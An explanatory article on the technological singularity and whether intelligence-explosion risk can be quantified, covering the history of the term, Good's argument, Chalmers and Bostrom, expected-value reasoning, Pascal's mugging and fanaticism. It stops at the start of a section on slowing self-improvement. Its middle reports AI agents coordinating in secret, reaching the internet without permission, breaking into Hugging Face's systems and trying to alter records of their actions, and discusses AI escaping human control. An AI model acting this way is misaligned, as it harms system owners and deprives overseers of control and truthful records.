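# The technological singularity, and whether the risk of an intelligence explosion can be quantified

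## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point past which technological change would be too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Writers disagree about what would cause it. The most discussed version today is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, those systems do the research better still, and progress keeps accelerating. The loop of AI systems producing better AI systems is called recursive self-improvement, and it could run for years without causing an intelligence explosion.

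Some people who expect an intelligence explosion treat the danger as having no upper limit. Others expect the loop of self-improvement to slow down, think analysts can estimate the danger much like other dangers, or believe any number put on it is meaningless. They disagree partly about facts and partly because of vocabulary. "Singularity" refers to several ideas that don't fit together well, and "risk" covers several quantities that people can dispute separately.

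### The history of the word

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, though he did use them for a different remark of von Neumann's immediately before it.

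In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. Nobody now knows whether either man had this technical meaning in mind, but it fits a breakdown of prediction better than it fits a curve that shoots upward.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the word "singularity" its present use. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The entry also quotes a short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. His complaint was partly professional, because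 a novelist who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann's idea, as reported in Ulam's article, referred to ordinary technological progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut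 of technical riches.

Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. If human brains turned out to be far more powerful than most engineers supposed, he wrote, hardware improvements might level off in the early 2000s because nobody would manage to automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would wake up, and the result would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a later talk on that prospect, opens with his shortest definition of the singularity: the creation of creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, after which events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

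The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word popular and changed its meaning. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period, not a single event, in which technology changes so rapidly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, the steady exponential growth of information technology drives this change, which ends with people merging with their machines. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. He put the singularity at around 2045. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of the book by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, that date rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society.

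Other definitions have appeared since. The blogger Nikola Danaylov collected some of them in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), which starts with an 1847 complaint about a mechanical calculator. The complaint's author wondered whether such machines might one day think of a plan to remedy their own defects.

### Good's argument

That 1847 worry is close to the main argument made today. The British statistician I. J. Good gave that argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), though, as Danaylov points out, he never used the word "singularity". His brief argument starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.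 Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, he wrote, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations of the passage, including Kurzweil's, leave out that proviso.

Good left one step unstated, which Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. Good's premises imply the first improvement, but they don't determine how large each later one is or how long it takes. If the first redesign adds half a unit of ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches one unit.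 Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for any such process, including one that levels off, and reserves "explosion" for rapid escalation.

In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen, which is still far short of infinite. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but judged it "odds on" that it did not, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was saying instead that an ultraintelligent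 machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

### Three schools, and a fourth usage

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools of thought. He did so in a post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that did much of the early work on AI risk. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

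Kurzweil's school of thought is called accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that we can use them to predict with fair precision when a given technology, such as AI, will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole past which an outsider cannot see. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version says that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess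 champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level.

Yudkowsky put himself with Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that when minds make technology that improves minds, the result is a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, the first leads to about ten in all and then the process dies out. At 1.1, the process has no natural stopping point, and intelligence rises far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits.

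Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would by then have far outpaced the old curve. Kurzweil (2005) does something very similar in *Epilogue*, the last part of the same book, which credits the civilization of 2099 with 10<sup>60</sup> calculations per second. The strong explosion and event horizon claims also conflict with each other, because saying that smarter machines will keep improving themselves up to the limits of physics is a prediction about what minds beyond our own will do.

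The scheme is better for classifying claims than people, because one person can make claims from more than one school. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the explosion school, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this, since it describes superhuman minds creating still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales. The same essay bases its dates on the steady improvement of hardware, which is reasoning from the accelerating change school.

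Yudkowsky was most irritated by a fourth usage, which he called "Apocalyptism". Someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article on the singularity and learns only that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge event, as a sort of geek religion. This version contains none of the three theses, so ridiculing it doesn't refute any of them. He was nearly as impatient with bare definitions, such as an old one that placed the singularity at the moment of fastest technological development, because they have no premises or consequences to argue about.

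Recent technical writing tends to follow the third school. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat the singularity as a hypothesized end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. This ordering fits Good's argument but fits Vinge's less well, because one of Vinge's four routes is biological and needs no AI.

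### The mathematical singularity

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. In a model of growth, it is a finite time at which some quantity grows past every limit. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/x, which exceeds any number as x shrinks toward zero. If x is the time left before a singularity ten years away, the quantity doubles in the first five years and reaches ten times its starting value after nine years, 100 times after 9.9, and 1,000 times after 9.99. Exponential growth never reaches a singularity. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it is always finite.

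Kurzweil's singularity is of the exponential kind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book, Kurzweil (2005) gave equations in which knowledge reaches infinity on a finite date, but he did not accept them because he found it hard to imagine "infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He preferred a curve on which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which is extremely steep but still finite on every date. He estimated that the universe could support at most about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second.

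This left him open to an objection from Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, who argued on his website *The Technium* that a curve of this kind looks the same from every point along it, so that someone drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, granted that exponential growth is smooth and has no special point. He said the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see beyond, and not to infinity. He argued that the level the curve has reached is what matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 machines, a few thousand scientists noticed, but when it grew from 10 million to 20 million at the same rate, the consequences were far larger. The reply is fair, but if the curve does not mark the date, then the date depends on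 somebody's judgement of how much change is enough.

Some current models of recursive self-improvement contain a mathematical singularity, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ord, who builds such models, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen to a real quantity. Researchers expect the equations to stop fitting before that point, as a population model stops fitting when the food runs out. The useful question is how far up the curve the equations remain accurate.

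### Risk, frequency and belief

"The singularity" is too vague to assign a probability to. Someone who gives it a 30 percent chance might mean the creation of any mind smarter than ours, a period of very fast change, or Good's runaway loop. Even "an intelligence explosion" needs a deadline and a threshold for how fast progress must go. Once the event is defined, its risk in the ordinary technical sense is its probability multiplied by its severity. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, each owner's expected loss is $300 a year, even though an owner actually loses either $300,000 or nothing. More generally, the expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

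The "one in a thousand" is a frequency, which an insurer gets by counting fires among similar houses. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. There are no past intelligence explosions to count, so people offer subjective probabilities, numbers for how strongly they believe a claim. Nick Bostrom (2009), a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, reports two examples. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century.

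Good was a Bayesian, meaning he held that reasoning may start from a personal degree of belief as long as evidence then revises it. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. His guess of 1978 was wrong, but his forecast of "more probable than not" by the year 2000 is harder to grade, because about four in ten sound 60 percent forecasts will still fail. One forecast about an intelligence explosion is too few to test someone's calibration, which is the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

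Some economists would say that no one should assign a probability to an intelligence explosion. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, either from the structure of the case, as with dice, or from records, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. Decision theorists now use "deep uncertainty" for situations where people cannot agree on probabilities for the outcomes, or cannot justify the ones they have. A Bayesian can always produce a probability under Knight's "uncertainty", but people dispute whether it carries any information.

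### Three quantities in place of one

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine can design a better machine, an explosion "will clearly occur", but that whether it leads to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race depends on how the machines handle it. The risk therefore depends on three quantities: the probability of an explosion, the probability of catastrophe if one happens, and the size of the loss. Most of this literature is about existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as an event that either causes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.

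The three are multiplied together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion this century, and a 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it happened. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. If the loss is the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 2 percent of 8 billion, or 160 million lives.

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It includes catastrophes that happen without an intelligence explosion, which this 2 percent leaves out. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in the 80 percent of cases where no explosion happens, those cases add 0.8 percentage points, for a p(doom) of 2.8 percent.

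People can reach the same 2 percent risk of catastrophe from quite different opinions. One person may think an explosion 20 percent likely, with a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, while another thinks it 80 percent likely, with a 2.5 percent chance. Evidence that AI research is speeding up should raise the first person's estimate of the chance of an explosion a good deal, but the second person's only a little. Evidence about whether people can control very capable systems bears on the chance that an explosion would end in catastrophe.

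The loss is the least settled of the three. It is 8 billion lives if we count only people now alive, but it could be, say, 100 trillion if we count everyone who might have lived had humanity survived. Using the larger figure raises the expected loss from 160 million lives to 2 trillion, even though both probabilities stay the same.

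## The view that the risk has no upper limit

People who treat the danger of an intelligence explosion as unlimited usually hold two beliefs. The first is that self-improving AI would far surpass human ability before anything stopped it. The second is that the resulting loss could be so large, or so permanent, that almost any sacrifice to prevent it would be justified. A person can consistently accept either belief and reject the other.

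### Why they expect a runaway

For decades academic philosophers paid little attention to Good's argument, which David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought was a shame. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke it into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they denied. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

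1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in a singularity expect. Each premise also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

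Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

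The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method used to build the first human-level system can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't make the result smarter. A more exact brain simulation would likewise only match the original brain more closely. Machine learning can be improved in this way, because engineers can refine the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. In 2010, Chalmers could only guess which method would succeed. Machine learning has since produced today's leading systems, so this premise now looks stronger.

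Good's argument is for the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose every system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest system is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve with each generation, as in Ord's example, progress levels off, and a first gain of 10 percent leads to a total gain of only about 21 percent.

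Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he thought the thesis plausible. He wrote that among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to separate someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing important. This comparison is weak evidence, because one gifted person's success with a new problem is a poor guide to the fortieth redesign of the same machine. But the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

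Chalmers argued that the case for an intelligence explosion can hold even if, as some critics claim, intelligence is not a single measurable thing. The case requires some ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and programming is an obvious candidate. That ability must also be correlated with others that people care about. An explosion in programming ability might bring one in scientific ability but not in wisdom, and Chalmers left open how far the various abilities would rise together. He thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was motivation, since people might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build successors.

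Chalmers said little about speed, which was Bostrom's main concern in the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group, summarises the chapter. Bostrom's model is one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so effort rises as intelligence rises. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as well, growth is super-exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, progress slows.

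Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around the human level. A project could, for instance, buy more hardware or have its AI read the whole internet. He concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not exclude decades.

The post questions this and rebuilds the argument in ten steps to find the weak one. The weak step is the assumption that fast progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or show that the crossover was near. The post estimates that if Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, its staff would save about 0.05 percent of their working time, far too little to drive the next improvement. Developers have also largely used up one of Bostrom's sources of easy progress by training their models on much of the internet long before those models reached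 human level.

### The September 2026 warning

The most prominent recent case for taking a runaway seriously came from 22 authors on 28 September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity and that their paper came from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which is much more modest than a hundredfold rise in intelligence.

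They concentrate on software, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. Better systems add to the research workforce, which then produces better systems. To estimate the size of this workforce, Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. AI systems in a research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million workers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's.

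Whether such a workforce would make progress accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, or how much further progress a given rise in effort yields. If this value is above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to make the next one come faster. The best estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. By one calculation, if returns stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. The error margins are wide, though, and in two of the three subfields the 90 percent range extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

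The paper describes three ways an explosion would raise the risks from advanced AI. One is that dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person.

Humans could also lose control. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults, and a system with the wrong aims could corrupt the training of its successors. The authors cite an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they coordinated over an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to alter the records of what they had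 done. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can get out of their test environments, but weaker evidence that they could stay out or that they would corrupt their successors.

Finally, checks on power could stop working. Courts, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest, and an intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a decisive one. A country that feared a rival would gain such a lead might attack first.

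The paper's case for urgency rests on timing: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after the equivalent of twenty years of progress at today's pace. Governments would therefore have to prepare before they knew whether an explosion was coming.

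Chan and colleagues never describe the risk as infinite, and they give no probability for an explosion or a catastrophe. They state in a note that returns to research must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits. They say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People who call the risk unbounded may mean that AI's capability has no known limit, that the loss includes all future generations, or that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

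A few arguments lead to infinite capability in theory. In 1996, Yudkowsky argued that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, and the AI systems doing the work run on the computers they improve, then the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence could still rise far beyond the human level. Capability would still have a limit, even if nobody can locate it. A high limit also affects the probability of a catastrophe more than its size, because a system a thousand times more capable than one that could kill everybody could not kill any more people, though people would be less likely to stop it.

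Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives would be lost if humanity never spread beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. A more speculative estimate counts simulated minds. A computer powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so the supercluster could run about 10<sup>38</sup> minds.

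Strictly, "astronomical waste" is the loss caused by delay. On the smaller estimate, every second's delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, if the aim is to maximise the expected number of good lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Many later writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction itself. *Astronomical waste*, an online encyclopedia entry, suggests "astronomical stakes" as a clearer phrase for that loss.

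These numbers are huge but finite, and Bostrom set infinite populations aside. They also depend on the moral view that failing to bring a happy person into existence is a loss comparable to a death. People who reject this view may hold that extinction is bad only for those who already exist. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, which he placed in the same range as the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some living people might survive long enough to enjoy the far future, and thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. That possibility would give living people an enormous amount to lose from extinction, but also a reason to reach that future quickly, since they may die of old age first.

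A mistake that people cannot correct is a different matter, and it need not involve large numbers. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the Cambridge paper, warns that superintelligent systems might "irreversibly escape human control". Engineers made aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes and changing later aircraft, which is possible only if people can still make changes after an accident. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If people can recover from it, they should expect one accident a century and can learn from it. If they can't, the chance of getting through the century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people cannot always leave such problems to later, wiser AI systems, as some hope to do.

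### Infinite impact and the dismal theorem

A few writers have used the word "infinite". *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin, 2015), a report by Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, lists AI with nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics and other risks. Its executive summary, *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, traces this category to the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that a nuclear explosion might end human life on Earth, and Robert Oppenheimer halted the project to have the calculation checked. The checkers concluded that Teller was wrong, but recommended further work because the problem was so complex.

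The two authors use "infinite" to mean infinite for all practical purposes. They still tried to give rough probabilities for the twelve impacts and wanted wider use of the ordinary methods of risk assessment, according to beSpacific's *Report*, a blog entry that carries the abstract. A literally infinite impact would make those probabilities useless. Infinity multiplied by one in a billion is still infinity, so an asteroid strike and a war between nuclear powers would have the same expected loss, and halving the probability of either would not reduce it.

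An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose the loss is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so that it is 2<sup>n</sup> with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. The probabilities add up to 1. Each possible loss multiplied by its probability is 1, so the expected loss is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet in 511 cases out of 512 the loss is no more than 512. Someone who watched this process for a few hundred rounds would see mostly small losses and badly underestimate the danger.

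The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considered people who must learn from limited data how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Their remaining uncertainty gives extreme outcomes a "fat tail", meaning that the probabilities shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that each further loss hurts more the poorer people already are, without any limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

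He took the theorem to show that a cost-benefit analysis of such a catastrophe depends heavily on how the analyst treats the worst cases, where the data are least informative. He did not recommend spending everything on the climate. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result requires both a sufficiently fat tail and a harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that these conditions hold less generally than people might assume from the theorem's fame.

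The theorem seems to suit an intelligence explosion well, as there have been no past explosions to learn from. But a fat tail produces an unlimited risk only if the losses have no limit. If the losses in the series above are deaths and cannot exceed the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss falls from infinity to about 34 deaths. The argument therefore also has to count future generations and assume that there will be no end to them.

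### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts only people alive today. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that recruits mathematicians to AI safety. He writes that if they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He means a tenth of a percentage point, which for a population of 8 billion gives 8 million lives.

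The table below repeats his calculation for larger populations. Its last column shows how small a reduction in risk would be worth as much as Gowers's eight million lives.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by 0.1 percentage point | Reduction worth 8 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 trillion future people | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 billion | 1 in 12.5 million |
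| One century of people across the supercluster | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 in 12.5 quadrillion |
| One century of simulated minds there | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>35</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>, roughly |

No one can tell whether a research grant lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 12.5 quadrillion or raises it by the same amount, but on the third row that difference amounts to millions of lives. As the stakes grow, the answer depends more on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

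### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky described this difficulty in 2007 under the name Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him with an enormous number of happy days. If Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion, and the mugger promises 10 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is ten happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more. Critics suspect that arguments from astronomical stakes work the same way, with the far future in place of the happy days.

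Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, it ranks that probability of some large enough prize above the sure benefit. Maximising expected value without a limit on value is fanatical by this definition. Most people find that absurd, but it is hard to reject, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). Trading a guaranteed rescue of one million people for a 99 percent chance of rescuing ten million seems an improvement. So does each further trade that multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of people by ten. After 2,000 trades, the chance of rescuing anyone is about one in 500 million. Anyone who prefers the original million must either refuse a trade that gives up only one percent of the chance for ten times the benefit, or deny that a series of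 improvements adds up to an improvement. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), concluded that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it.

One way to refuse the trades is to put an upper limit on value, which economists call a bounded utility function. Suppose the value of N lives is N / (N + 8 billion). Eight billion lives are then worth 0.5, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. Including the future can at most double the loss from extinction, so the arguments from the mugger and the supercluster become much weaker. But the function gives strange results for large populations. To a civilization that already had 100 trillion people, another 100 trillion would matter about as much as 1.3 million more people would matter to ours. The theory also doesn't determine where the limit should be, and the answer changes with the limit chosen.

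### How long the future would last

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI progress will run away, objects to the size of the stakes on other grounds. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that preventing one catastrophe saves only the part of the future that later catastrophes would leave. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity lasts five centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.2 × 5, or one century of human life. If the risk is 1 percent per century, humanity lasts a hundred centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.01 × 100, which is also one century.

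The belief that the risk is high is hard to reconcile with the belief that the future is vast. A future of 100 trillion people is 10,000 centuries with 10 billion people in each, and humanity can expect to last that long only if the risk averages about one in 10,000 per century. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, the expected future is 50 billion people, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 million lives instead of 100 billion.

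The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", and that the risk will fall to almost nothing once people have settled other planets, or once a superintelligence that shares human values protects them from other dangers. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall weak. The fall would have to be very large and last for a very long time, and settling other planets would not by itself protect people from a hostile superintelligence. Believers in an intelligence explosion can make this reply more plausibly than most, because they already expect machines powerful enough to change the risk permanently. But they then have to defend a forecast about thousands of centuries, which is much harder than defending one about the next few decades.

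### Unlimited gains

An explosion might also go well. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the settled supercluster would be another. If the possible gains are as unlimited as the possible losses, the expected value can be undefined. If a fair coin decides whether each amount in the series with losses of 2<sup>n</sup> is a loss or a gain, each possible gain adds ½ to the expected value and each possible loss subtracts ½. The total is zero if each gain is paired with a loss, rises forever if two gains are added for each loss, and falls forever if two losses are added for each gain. All three methods use the same terms, so the gamble has no expected value.

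Arguing for caution from an infinite loss faces a serious problem, because advocates of speed can argue in the same way from an infinite gain and add that a pause carries some chance of losing it. Most defenders of caution therefore argue from stakes that are astronomical but finite. With finite stakes, Bostrom's comparison clearly favors safety over speed, because a few years' delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future and extinction would lose all of it. Others keep the infinite values and compare policies only by how likely each is to avoid catastrophe. That rule also gives an answer, but it ranks a policy that lowers the risk by one in a trillion above one that ends world poverty.

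### Without infinite stakes

Many people who worry about an intelligence explosion reply that none of this affects them, because they think the probability is several percent or more. A 3 percent risk to 8 billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives, about as many as die from all causes worldwide in four years. Gowers notes that in some circles it is not extreme to put the chance that AI kills everyone within five years at 30 percent. Nobody calls it Pascal's mugging when an insurer worries about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a house fire, and a 3 percent chance is thirty times as high. The argument works with a bounded utility function and for people who give future generations no weight. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply either, because the argument concerns people who are already alive.

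The argument applies less easily to individuals. One researcher's career might reduce the risk by one in a billion, for an expected gain of eight lives. That is worth having, but someone who ignores very small probabilities on principle could still decline to pursue it. Governments and large AI companies can't appeal to that principle, because their decisions might change the risk by whole percentage points.

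Limiting the stakes in this way makes the expected loss depend on the probability, whereas before it was infinite for any probability above zero. At 5 percent, the expected loss among people now alive is 400 million lives, and at 0.005 percent it is 400,000, fewer than malaria kills in a year.

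## The view that self-improvement would slow down

Some people assign a very low probability to catastrophe because they doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Most of them accept that AI systems already help to build better ones, but they expect each round of improvement to be harder than the last, so that progress continues at a steady pace or fades before it goes very far.

### How much growth an explosion needs

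Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough philosophical case for this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI systems may approach the human level. He disputes that self-improving systems will then get smarter at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person.

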